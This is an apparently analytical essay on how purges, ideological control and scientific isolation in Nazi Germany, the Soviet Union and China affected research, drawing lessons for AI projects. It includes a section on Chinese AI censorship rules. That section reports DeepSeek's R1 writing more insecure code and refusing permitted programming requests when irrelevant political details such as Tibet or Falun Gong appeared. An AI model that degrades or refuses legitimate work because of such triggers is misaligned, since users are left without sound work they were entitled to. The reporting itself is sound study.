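For an AI project, though, losing a data centre may do as much damage as losing staff. Science now depends much more on expensive equipment than it did in the 1930s. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, which found a large and lasting fall in output among scientists who lost specialised equipment. AI chips are specialised and hard for some countries to replace, so they may be more like this equipment than like an ordinary university building.

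Other countries could gain from Germany's losses. The United States eventually took the largest share of the dismissed scientists, and others went to places such as Britain, Turkey and Palestine. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger measured part of the American gain in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014). After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the fields of chemistry in which the émigrés had worked, relative to the fields of other German chemists.

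Most of this increase came from researchers new to those fields. The Americans already working in them did not become much more productive. This fits the German results well. In both countries, leading scientists seem to have made less difference to established colleagues in the same place than to people starting out or changing fields.

A regime that expels scientists loses their work and may also strengthen a rival that takes them in. Imprisoning or killing the scientists, or closing the border, keeps them from working for the rival. This may be one reason some regimes prefer to stop their experts from leaving, although imprisoning experts harms research at home as much as expelling them does.

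### Kharkov

The Ukrainian Physics and Technology Institute in Kharkov was one of the best physics laboratories in the Soviet Union in the mid-1930s. Lev Landau, later a Nobel laureate, led its theorists, and Lev Shubnikov ran its low-temperature laboratory. The institute had close links with physicists abroad, and several foreigners worked there, including Fritz Houtermans, a Communist who had left Germany after the Nazis took power.

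In 1937 and 1938 the secret police arrested at least ten people connected with the institute and shot five of them, including Shubnikov. They accused scientists of spying or sabotage and extracted false confessions. They also arrested Houtermans and the Austrian physicist Alexander Weissberg, and in 1940 they handed both to Nazi Germany. Landau had moved to Moscow in 1937, but the police arrested him there the following year. He spent a year in prison before the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa persuaded the government to release him.

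The arrests broke up one of the country's strongest research groups. Shubnikov was 36 when he died. He and his colleagues had recently shown how certain alloys that conduct electricity without resistance behave in a magnetic field. Alloys of this kind later made very powerful magnets possible. The Soviet physicist Alexei Abrikosov did not publish the theory that explained the group's results until 1957.

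But the institute survived, and after the war it contributed to the Soviet nuclear programme. Landau went back to research soon after his release and developed the work on liquid helium for which he later received the Nobel Prize. The Soviet Union had trained enough physicists that it could kill some of its best and still have a strong physics community. The purge at Kharkov destroyed a leading group, but it is rather poor evidence that a purge can destroy a country's ability to do physics.

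### Pulkovo

Pulkovo, just outside Leningrad, was the Soviet Union's leading observatory. On the night of 6 November 1936, the police arrested six of its astronomers. They arrested two more in December, then the observatory's scientific secretary in February 1937 and its director, Boris Gerasimovich, in June. Gerasimovich was convicted on 30 November and shot the same day. Most of the other nine were also executed or died in custody, although Nikolai Kozyrev survived the camps and returned to astronomy. Across the country, more than two dozen astronomers were victims of the purge.

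Some of the pressure came from inside the profession. Vartan Ter-Oganezov, a poorly qualified astronomer and enthusiastic Marxist, sat on several committees that investigated Pulkovo and repeatedly pushed for damaging findings when the other members didn't. At a meeting in October 1937, he accused Gerasimovich and his colleagues of, among other things, paying too little attention to training new astronomers, although the police had by then arrested many of the people who could have done the training.

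Denunciations of this kind make it hard for a ruler to control who is purged. Even if Stalin had wanted to spare the best astronomers, he would have relied partly on reports from people who stood to benefit from their removal. Ter-Oganezov had already taken over an astronomy journal after the police arrested its editor in 1930. But he lost influence after 1937, and the journal closed. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, Soviet astronomers openly opposed him and voted to keep him off the committee of their main society.

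It is difficult to say how much observing and theoretical work Pulkovo lost through the arrests, because the fighting around Leningrad destroyed the observatory's buildings a few years later and it did not reopen until 1954. Any count of its publications would mix the effects of the purge with those of the war. The same is true of the Kharkov institute, because the German army occupied the city in 1941.

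### Counting the damage in the Soviet Union and China

Stalin's purges are harder to study with Waldinger's method. The Nazi law selected people mainly by ancestry, which had little to do with whether their department was improving or declining. Soviet arrests often followed denunciations, personal quarrels or contacts abroad, and the most prominent scientists tended to have more of all three. A fall in output after an arrest might therefore have begun with the conflict that led to it.

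In *Enemies of the People*, Gerhard Toews and Pierre-Louis Vézina studied the educated and successful people whom Stalin's government sent to labour camps as political enemies, many of whom stayed nearby after their release. Areas around camps that held a larger share of these prisoners are richer today and have better-educated inhabitants. Some of the skills that the purge removed from Soviet cities seem to have survived elsewhere and passed to later generations. But this is evidence about regional prosperity, and a region can prosper without producing any frontier research.

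China's Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, damaged research through arrests and the disruption of university education. According to Chinese figures, 131 of the 171 senior members at the Beijing headquarters of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had been persecuted by the end of 1968. Across the academy, 229 people died as a result of persecution. Universities stopped admitting students in 1966. When they resumed in the early 1970s, they chose students largely by class background and political record, and the national entrance examination did not return until 1977.

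Xin Meng and Robert Gregory estimated in 2007 that more than half of the people in the affected age group who would have earned a university degree without the Cultural Revolution never did. In terms of the earlier illustration, the Cultural Revolution raised *a* by persecuting scientists and reduced *h* by closing the universities. A field of 2,000 people that lost 5% a year and hired nobody for ten years would shrink to about 1,200, even if the police never arrested anyone.

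A missing generation of researchers is also hard to replace. A government can reopen universities in a year, but it can't quickly produce people with fifteen years of research experience. China took decades to recover by training a new generation and sending many students abroad.

### Damage and inability

These cases show that purges can do great and lasting damage to research, but a country that purges its scientists may still be able to build a particular technology. Waldinger's studies measure publications, citations and careers. A regime could lose a third of its important papers and still have enough capable engineers for one project it cared about. Germany built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, a decade after it dismissed 15% of its university researchers.

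According to Waldinger, careful quantitative studies find that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift in scientific leadership from Germany to the United States, though popular accounts often blame them. Göttingen's collapse is a poor measure of what happened to the whole country.

The evidence for the retention argument is weaker on whether experts would leave by choice. Nazi Germany forced most of its Jewish scientists out, so we can't infer much from their departure about how many experts would choose to leave under milder repression. Franck, Haber and von Mises could have stayed for a time but left anyway. However, they belonged to a group that the regime openly hated.

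The damage a purge does to an AI project would also depend on timing. If it removed the few people who knew how to train a large model, the project might stall within weeks. Losing teachers would hardly matter to a project that had to finish in three years, because the students those teachers would have trained would still be studying. But both losses would eventually harm a country that had to stay at the frontier for twenty years.

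## What ideological control does to the research that continues

A regime can ruin a field even if most of its scientists stay. The retention argument covers experts who withhold effort, but experts can also work hard for years on a wrong theory because the authorities have forbidden the right one.

Ideological control damages the research that continues in three ways, all of which affected Soviet genetics at the same time. When officials use a doctrine to settle factual questions, no experiment can overturn the answer they have chosen. When they promote people for loyalty, weaker scientists end up deciding who gets posts, journal space and students. When they cut contact with foreign work, researchers repeat what others have already done or never hear of a method they need.

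### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, became famous in the late 1920s for vernalisation, the soaking and chilling of winter wheat seeds so that the plants ripen after a spring sowing. The effect is real, and others had described it before him. But Lysenko claimed far larger harvests than his trials could support, and he later claimed that plants passed the effects of the treatment on to their offspring. This contradicted genetics, which held that plants inherit traits through genes and that chilling seeds does not alter those genes.

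He made these claims while Soviet farming was in crisis after Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms. Geneticists said that breeding a better wheat would take about ten years, and Lysenko promised one in two or three years. He also presented the scientific dispute as a political one. In February 1935 he told a congress of farm workers that class enemies were at work in science too, and Stalin, who was in the audience, called out "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!"

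Lysenko's main opponent was Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who had built one of the world's largest seed collections in Leningrad. Vavilov had encouraged Lysenko's early work, but by 1936 the two were in open conflict. The government called off an international genetics congress due to meet in Moscow in 1937. When the congress met in Edinburgh two years later, it elected Vavilov its president, but the Soviet government did not let him attend. The police had meanwhile arrested two successive heads of the Soviet agricultural academy, and Lysenko took over the post in 1938.

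The police arrested Vavilov in August 1940 while he was collecting plants in western Ukraine. A court sentenced him to death for sabotage and spying. The authorities later commuted the sentence to twenty years in prison, and he died in Saratov prison in January 1943 after prolonged malnutrition. Lysenko succeeded him as director of the Academy of Sciences' genetics institute.

Genetics was not yet illegal, and after the war Lysenko's position weakened. Soviet scientists had renewed contact with their wartime allies, and Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist, became president of the Academy of Sciences. In the spring of 1948 even the party's head of science, Yuri Zhdanov, criticised Lysenko. Lysenko complained to Stalin that his work had become difficult, and Stalin decided to end the dispute in Lysenko's favour.

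Lysenko and his allies prepared a special session of the agricultural academy in secret. On 15 July the government appointed 35 members to the academy without an election, from a list of Lysenko's supporters that Stalin had signed. Many of Lysenko's opponents never received notice of the meeting. Stalin also edited Lysenko's speech. He deleted a section on the false foundations of "bourgeois biology" and replaced the word "bourgeois" with terms such as "reactionary", because he did not accept that each class had its own science. Stalin did more than anyone else to ban genetics even though he rejected the most Marxist argument for banning it, so Lysenko needed his support more than a correct reading of Marx.

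The session ran from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Several geneticists defended their field, but Lysenko told the delegates that the party leadership had approved his report, which meant that anyone who still disagreed was disobeying the party. The geneticist Anton Zhebrak then wrote to the newspaper Pravda that, as a party member, he could no longer hold views that the Central Committee considered mistaken. His letter mentioned no new evidence about heredity. Iosif Rapoport, who refused to give in, lost his party membership.

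The minister of higher education soon ordered universities to rewrite their courses, change the topics of doctoral dissertations and appoint Lysenko's followers. By one estimate, about 300 geneticists lost their jobs or had to move to other fields. Moscow and Leningrad universities replaced almost all the teachers in their biology faculties. Lysenko's ally Isaak Prezent, who had no education in biology, took over the course on Darwinism at both universities.

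Dismissing three hundred people, in a country with tens of thousands of scientists, did much more harm than the number suggests. Those dismissed included the people who taught genetics, and their replacements taught students that the subject was false. Soviet universities were still teaching Lysenko's biology when James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. Nikita Khrushchev, who came to power after Stalin, also protected Lysenko. Official commissions declared Lysenko's work unreliable only in 1965, the year after Khrushchev lost power.

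It is harder to say how much this harmed Soviet farming. Collectivisation and grain seizures explain the famine of 1932 and 1933 far better than Lysenko does, though he is sometimes blamed for it, because he had little power at the time. The harm to Soviet science is clearer. The Soviet Union had been among the leaders in genetics, but it missed the beginnings of molecular biology, and its leading biologists were still trying to catch up in genetic engineering in the early 1970s. The ban set Soviet genetics back by a generation, but it did not stop the state from building Biopreparat.

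### The attack on cybernetics

Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, animals and organisations, was closer to AI than anything else Soviet ideologists attacked. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book.

The attack began almost by accident. In 1950 the party wanted more anti-American propaganda, and newspaper editors were looking for targets. A science journalist, Boris Agapov, saw an issue of Time magazine about a new computer and wrote an article that mocked American excitement over thinking machines and called Wiener a charlatan. No official had ordered the article, and it did not use the word "cybernetics", but other writers took it as reflecting the official view, and libraries withdrew Wiener's book.

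The historian Slava Gerovitch has shown that each new critic of cybernetics went a little further than the last. By 1954 a standard philosophical dictionary described cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience and an instrument of war. Only about ten publications attacked the field, and most of their authors had not read Wiener. Nobody had to plan the campaign, because writers kept it going for fear of seeming too mild.

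Soviet engineers built computers throughout these years. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev had the country's first electronic computer in regular use by the end of 1951. According to Zhdanov, Stalin never opposed cybernetics and wanted better computers. Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, found Wiener's book, which ordinary libraries had removed, in the secret library of a Moscow computer design bureau. He read it and decided that it was serious science.

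Kitov and the mathematician Alexey Lyapunov wrote a defence of cybernetics in 1952. In 1955 they and Sergei Sobolev published an article in the country's main philosophical journal. They avoided philosophy and presented Wiener as a critic of capitalism. In the same issue, the philosopher Ernst Kolman quoted Marxist authorities to argue that the opponents of cybernetics were the ones who had strayed from doctrine.

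Official opinion then swung to strong support. A Russian translation of Wiener's book appeared in 1958, the Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics the following year, and in 1961 the Communist Party declared the field one of the main tools for creating a communist society. By 1967 the council covered as many as 15 disciplines, including "legal cybernetics". Gerovitch describes how ambitious scientists used the word "cybernetics" to advance their careers. Scientists who thought some of the work was worthless now had to criticise a party priority to say so.

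It is unclear how much the campaign set back Soviet computing. Aksel Berg, a deputy defence minister, blamed it in secret reports for the poor state of the field, but he had a reason to stress the damage because he wanted more support for cybernetics. Wiener, who visited the country in 1960, told an American interviewer a few years later that Soviet scientists were slightly behind in hardware but ahead in the theory of automation. The later Soviet lag in computers also had other causes, including the decision to copy IBM's machines.

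### Why genetics took so much longer to recover

The campaign against cybernetics lasted about five years, while genetics was under attack for three decades and effectively banned for much of the second half.

The biggest difference was probably that Lysenko controlled an academy, a research institute, journals and hundreds of appointments. If genetics was right, his followers had no claim to their jobs. The critics of cybernetics were journalists and philosophers with no rival theory of computing and no computing institutes to lose, so they could move on to another subject.

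Lysenko also had the personal support of both Stalin and Khrushchev, so scientists who wanted to restore genetics had to tell one of them that he had been wrong. Restoring cybernetics was less dangerous because no leader had publicly condemned it.

The armed forces also cared much more about computers, which they needed for missiles, air defence and nuclear weapons. A computer that gives wrong answers soon embarrasses whoever ordered it. A bad theory of wheat is easier to defend, because officials can blame a poor harvest on the weather, lazy farm workers or saboteurs. Physics had similar protection. The party planned a conference against "idealism" in physics for early 1949, but it never took place, partly because the bomb project needed the physicists.

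Cybernetics, unlike genetics, had not lost its teachers. Mathematicians who had spent the early 1950s on other problems could start using the forbidden word "cybernetics" in 1955. In genetics, a cohort of students had learned Lysenko's false theories, and the people who could have corrected them were dead, retired or working elsewhere. Some surviving geneticists returned to research under the name "biological cybernetics", which allowed them to study heredity without challenging Lysenko by name.

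AI resembles cybernetics more than genetics in most of these respects. Armies want it, and people can fairly easily check whether a model can write a working program. A doctrine about AI would do the most harm if it created a large group of officials and researchers whose careers depended on the doctrine.

### "German physics" and the German bomb

Some German physicists wanted to impose ideology on physics, as Lysenko did on genetics. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both experimental physicists with Nobel Prizes, led this "German physics" movement. They held that race shaped science and rejected Einstein's relativity and much of quantum theory as abstract "Jewish" inventions. Both had supported Hitler since the 1920s, and the new Nazi government rewarded Stark with control of a major physics institute and, for a time, the main research funding body.

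Opponents of modern theoretical physics had some important successes in Nazi Germany. In July 1937 an SS newspaper attacked Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, as a "white Jew". Heisenberg had hoped to succeed his teacher Arnold Sommerfeld as professor of theoretical physics in Munich, which had been one of the best places in the world to study the subject. In 1939 the post went instead to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer who opposed modern theory and could not teach it properly.

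But the movement never took over all of German physics. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had Heisenberg investigated for about a year and then cleared him. Heisenberg could teach relativity as long as he did not praise Einstein. At a debate in Munich in November 1940, representatives of both sides agreed that relativity and quantum mechanics were established parts of physics. By 1942, the government cared more about usable weapons than about who had developed a theory. That year, Heisenberg became the head of Germany's leading physics institute, in Berlin.

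People often say that Germany failed to build an atomic bomb because it rejected "Jewish physics". Samuel Goudsmit, the Dutch-American physicist who led the scientific side of an Allied mission to investigate the German project, did much to popularise this view. In his 1947 book *Alsos* he argued that Nazi dogma and political interference had ruined German science and that a free society would always do better.

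The historian Mark Walker disagrees, most fully in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the army started a uranium project within weeks of the outbreak of war. Its physicists used relativity and quantum mechanics whenever they needed them. Walker finds that the German and American projects got broadly similar results until about the winter of 1941 to 1942.

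The army then asked whether nuclear weapons could affect the war, which German leaders still expected to end fairly soon. It concluded that the weapons could not, and passed the project to civilian control. American officials asked much the same question but expected a longer war, and decided to build a bomb. Their programme, the Manhattan Project, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The German project probably never had more than a hundred or so scientists, and it depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that saboteurs and bombers attacked. It produced neither a self-sustaining nuclear reaction nor a bomb.

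Some historians think the German scientists also made serious mistakes. Paul Lawrence Rose, for example, argued that Heisenberg greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb would need. If so, the army's decision may have rested partly on bad physics. That wouldn't show that Lenard's doctrine caused the error, since Heisenberg was its best-known target. A more plausible explanation is that Heisenberg had fewer colleagues left who could check his work and were willing to contradict him.

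Walker's explanation seems more convincing than Goudsmit's, especially because Britain lacked the resources to build a bomb in wartime and moved its effort to North America, even though it had many of the émigré physicists, had no racial doctrine and worked out early that a bomb was possible. The 1933 dismissals did help the Allied project, which employed several of the scientists Germany had driven out, but that is evidence about the effects of expelling scientists, not of ideological control over the research that continued. "German physics" damaged teaching and some appointments, and the government stopped listening to its supporters when they became an obstacle.

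### What isolation costs

Doctrine and loyalty tests are hard to measure, but economists have good ways to study the loss of foreign contact. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses the First World War, which split the scientific world into the Allies (including Britain, France and later the United States) and the Central Powers (including Germany and Austria-Hungary). After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

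The break was severe. Date stamps at Harvard's library show that before the war, a German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still arrived 100 days late. The international congress of mathematicians in 1908 was attended by 174 Germans, but none attended in 1920 or 1924 because the organisers did not invite them.

Iaria and colleagues collected the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and traced where their authors worked and whom they cited. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in this way, which suggests that scientists did not know about the newer work, rather than that they refused to cite an enemy.

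To test whether this made scientists less productive, the study compared fields that had depended on foreign research with fields that had not. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading work from the other camp, while American biologists had relied more on American work. Although both groups lived through the same war in the same country, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists' after 1914. Similar comparisons across countries and fields showed declines in research worthy of a Nobel nomination and in new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

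The losses came mainly from losing access to the very best papers. Scientists who had depended on the top 1% of papers, measured by citations, lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much as the other half in absolute terms. A regime that cuts its researchers off from work abroad therefore does the most harm to its most productive scientists.

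These comparisons are between groups of scientists, so they do not show how much either camp's research fell in total. Unless their government blocks it, researchers in almost any country can now read a new AI paper within hours, rather than waiting 500 days for a journal to cross the Atlantic. However, leading AI companies now keep many of their methods secret from outsiders in every country.

Communist governments isolated their scientists for much longer than the wartime boycott lasted. In *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (2014), Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin measured this isolation using book translations, which record the ideas a country let in. After communism collapsed, translations from Western languages into the languages of communist countries rose about fivefold and reached Western levels, while translations among the communist countries' languages fell by two-thirds. The catch-up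 was complete in the sciences but only partial in fields such as history. Readers had evidently wanted Western science all along. The study counts only books, though, and scientists behind the Iron Curtain could often read foreign journals untranslated.

Soviet mathematics is the best evidence that an isolated field can still be excellent. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, describes how Soviet mathematicians began publishing almost entirely at home and in Russian after a 1936 press campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals. The authorities also opened mathematicians' letters from abroad and required permission for foreign publications and conference talks.

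Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialize in different fields. In the late 1980s Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but for every American paper in the same field, Soviet authors published 1.4 on integral equations and only 0.06 on statistics. Lawrence Shepp, an American mathematician who had been in contact with Soviet colleagues since 1964, told Borjas and Doran that this had little to do with funding, and that statistics was politically dangerous because it meant working with sensitive data.

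When the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its roughly 12,200 active mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in America published 20 more papers and received 143 more citations than the average American mathematician. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done extensive work on such questions.

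The comparison makes Soviet mathematics look better than it was, because the mathematicians who moved to the United States were much better than the Soviet average. But American citations to Soviet research roughly tripled after 1990, and citations to papers written before the Soviet Union collapsed also rose. Americans had overlooked good work that was often already available in translation.

Mathematics may also be the easiest science to do in isolation, since it needs little equipment. The Soviet Union had plenty of mathematical talent, and a great mathematician such as Andrey Kolmogorov could train a school of students in Moscow. In computer science, which needed expensive machines, Soviet researchers published far less than Americans even in the 1980s. AI needs both mathematical talent and machines, so Soviet success in mathematics is encouraging for an isolated regime only if the regime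 can also obtain chips.

The effects of international isolation can be hard to separate from those of a government's domestic policy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western institutions cut ties with Russian science. Russian researchers published 6,265 papers in Web of Science journals in January 2022 and 3,282 in January 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*. Yet the share of papers with a foreign co-author stayed at around 40%. The article attributes the decline mainly to domestic policy, including budget cuts, repression in universities and the departure of leading scientists. A comparison of two months is weak evidence, and some Russian authors may have moved to journals that the database does not cover. But if isolation were the main cause, the share of papers with a foreign co-author would probably have fallen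 much more.

### China's rules for what AI may say

China controls speech more tightly than almost any other country with a large AI industry, so it is the obvious place to ask whether doctrine harms AI. The main regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, took effect in August 2023. It requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that, among other things, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or encourages separatism. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

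In February 2024, a standards committee published guidance on how companies should test their models. It lists 31 risks, starting with political content. Before training, developers should examine each data source and reject any with more than 5% illegal or harmful material. They also need a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

Testers then draw 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a second test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse. A third uses questions that it should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5%. This limit stops companies from making a model safe by having it avoid politics altogether. A national standard based on this document came into force in November 2025. The Financial Times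 reported in July 2024 that the internet regulator was also testing models itself, putting large batches of questions to those from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

In January 2025 the American software company Promptfoo asked R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about 1,360 questions on topics that are sensitive in China. R1 refused to answer about 85% of them. Promptfoo designed the questions to provoke refusals, so the result doesn't show how often R1 refuses ordinary users.

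Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, using 145 questions about Chinese politics put to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and were more often inaccurate when they did answer. Many of the models are now old, and the training data could also explain part of the difference, because it included Chinese websites that were already censored.

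The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center ran copies of the models on its own computers, so the bias was in the weights rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's website. The center is part of a government that competes with China, but anyone can download the models and check its findings.

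### Does censorship make a model less capable?

Censorship could weaken a model because filtering removes data, compliance takes up engineers' time, and training the model to avoid some subjects might change how it behaves on others.

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, provided some evidence that censorship had not greatly reduced R1's general ability. Its staff identified about 300 topics on which R1 was censored and trained the model further to answer questions about them. They published the result as R1 1776, which discussed the forbidden topics and scored about the same as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning. If censorship had been holding R1 back, removing it might have raised those scores. But Perplexity was promoting its own model, and further training could not show what R1 would have learned from data that DeepSeek had left out at the start.

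The best evidence that ideological control can make a model's work worse comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company. In November 2025 it reported a test in which its researchers asked R1 to write programs and added politically sensitive details that were irrelevant to the task. About 19% of the programs had serious security flaws when the request had no such details, compared with about 27% when it said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused nearly half of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after working out a complete plan for the program.

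CrowdStrike suggested that R1 had learned negative associations with certain words, and that these had affected its programming. Nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm this explanation, and the finding concerns one model. Still, R1 did worse at a skill that has nothing to do with politics. The effect seems narrow, since most programming requests mention neither Tibet nor Falun Gong.

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on many tests, but Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips, so the gap is weak evidence about the effects of censorship. The measured harm to performance from censorship is small so far, probably because the party's doctrine concerns models' political output. The party has no official theory of how neural networks learn, comparable to Lysenko's theory of how plants inherit traits, and Chinese engineers can run any training experiment their chips allow.

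Ideological control could do more harm when officials use the models. A ruler whose subordinates hide bad news might hope to get accurate information from an AI system, but a model trained to give approved answers about unrest or the economy could repeat the same errors. The 2023 regulation leaves a way around this problem because it does not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A ministry, a weapons laboratory or a company's research team can therefore work with a model that never went through the political tests.

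## How Stalin's and Mao's states kept weapons scientists at work

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, a year after it banned genetics and about a decade after its police had shot some of its best physicists. China tested one in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, during the Cultural Revolution. These programmes are the main historical evidence against the retention argument, because both governments terrorised educated people and still built weapons that only a few countries had mastered.

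Both states used protected enclaves, research programmes that a regime shields from the ideological control it imposes elsewhere. They also used rewards, fences and prisons, and many of the scientists wanted to do the work.

### How the two states held on to their experts

The simplest way to keep weapons scientists at work was to give them privileges. In January 1946 Stalin summoned Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet atomic project, and told him not to look for cheap solutions. Stalin said that the country, though much of it had been ruined by the war, could still afford to let a few thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. In March the government raised scientists' pay and privileges in every field. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov writes in *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996) that scientists became an elite group alongside party officials, industrial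 managers and the military, and that under Stalin more privilege always meant more danger and tighter control.

The Soviet government also used prestige, giving the project's leaders its highest honours after the 1949 test. According to a story that circulated among the physicists, officials matched each man's award to the punishment he would have received if the bomb had failed. Those who would have been shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those who would have gone to prison got a lesser award. The story may not be true, but the scientists did have reason to expect honours for success and punishment for failure.

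A powerful patron could also protect scientists from ideologues. Lev Altshuler, an explosives expert at the main Soviet weapons laboratory, told a visiting political commission that he disagreed with Lysenko's biology. Anywhere else, that could have ended his career. His director, Yuli Khariton, called Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's longtime secret police chief, who ran the atomic project. Beria asked whether the project needed Altshuler, and then let him stay.

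Closed borders kept scientists from leaving. George Gamow, the only nuclear physicist at what became the Academy of Sciences' physics institute, stayed in the West after a trip abroad in late 1933. The next year Pyotr Kapitsa, who had worked in Cambridge for more than a decade, came home for a visit, and the Soviet government refused to let him go back. It then bought his Cambridge equipment and built him an institute in Moscow. Kapitsa was furious at first but did some of his best work there.

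The Soviet state also kept weapons scientists in closed cities. In 1946 the government took over the small town of Sarov, put a fence around it, removed it from maps and gave it the code name Arzamas-16. Khariton's weapons designers lived there with their families. They had better food and housing than most Soviet citizens, but they needed permission to leave, and censors read their letters.

The harshest method was the sharashka, a prison laboratory in which arrested scientists and engineers worked.

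Finally, many scientists believed in what they were doing. The German invasion had killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, and the atomic bombings of Japan suggested that the next war might be worse. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that he had thought of himself as a soldier in a scientific war. Kurchatov was thrilled by Stalin's love for Russia, according to notes quoted in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), The American Spectator's review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project.

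It is hard to tell how much each method contributed, because scientists usually experienced several at once. A physicist with a country house, no passport and a brother killed at the front might have stayed for any of these reasons. The uncertainty matters because a regime that nobody wants to defend would have to rely much more on money and force to keep its scientists.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

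Soviet physicists were near the forefront of nuclear research before the war. In 1940 two of Kurchatov's younger colleagues discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most of this research.

Espionage helped restart Soviet nuclear research. In 1941, a secret British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Soviet intelligence obtained its report. The New York Review of Books quotes Holloway's conclusion that the source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the British officials who spied for Moscow. In 1942, Stalin consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence, then decided to go ahead despite the German army's advance and severe shortages across the country.

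Kurchatov took charge in 1943 and read the stolen documents. They suggested an easier way to get bomb material than separating the two kinds of natural uranium, which are chemically identical. A reactor could turn some of its uranium into plutonium, which chemists could extract because it is a different element. Kurchatov used the documents to choose research directions but could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from.

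The Soviet bomb project stayed small until the United States bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks later Stalin put Beria in charge of a committee with almost unlimited powers. Beria knew no physics but could order ministries to deliver what the scientists needed. He also controlled an enormous prison labour force, which mined uranium and built laboratories and factories. Kurchatov's first reactor started in Moscow in December 1946, and a much larger one began making plutonium in the Urals in 1948.

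Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist and Communist who worked at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Khariton's group could have designed its own, but the project's leaders chose to copy the American one first because they could not risk a failure. The copy exploded on 29 August 1949. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a design of its own that was much lighter and about twice as powerful.

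Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, which is a large gain, but the state still needed its scientists. Beria suspected that the intelligence might be a trick, so physicists had to check it by experiment. They also had to purify uranium and graphite, run reactors and handle plutonium, all of which require much tacit knowledge. German specialists taken to the Soviet Union after the war helped with some of this, particularly with producing uranium metal.

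In the late 1940s, the United States had very little information about the Soviet bomb project, and estimates of when it would succeed varied widely (Holloway 1996). Britain, a democracy whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952. The comparison suggests that money and determination can matter more than freedom when a country is trying to repeat what another has already done. It does not show that dictatorship helps, because Britain spent far less than the Soviet Union.

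The hydrogen bomb is stronger evidence against the retention argument, because Soviet scientists who could not leave nearly kept up with the United States, which was free and much richer. Spies were much less useful, since the early American idea that Fuchs had reported mostly did not work. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one based on similar principles three years later.

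Not everyone cooperated. Kapitsa quarrelled with Beria over how to organise the project, left it, and in 1946 lost the institute the government had built for him. The project succeeded without him, because the country had plenty of other good physicists.

### Did the bomb save Soviet physics?

Soviet physics escaped the kind of ban that destroyed genetics. The evidence that it was spared because Stalin needed the bomb is weaker than the usual explanation implies, so the case doesn't prove that dictators will protect any science they depend on, though it is often taken as proof.

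After Lysenko's victory in August 1948, physicists at Moscow University saw a chance to attack their rivals at the Academy of Sciences, who dominated the country's journals and research money. Time reported that the Soviet state had left physicists alone while it struggled to make a bomb, but was now bringing them into line too. A committee planned a national conference of 600 people for 21 March 1949. It held 41 long sessions to rehearse the speeches, in which the university's supporters accused prominent physicists, most of them Jewish, of "idealism" and of grovelling to the West. The committee invited its targets to confess and printed the invitations, but the conference did not take place that day.

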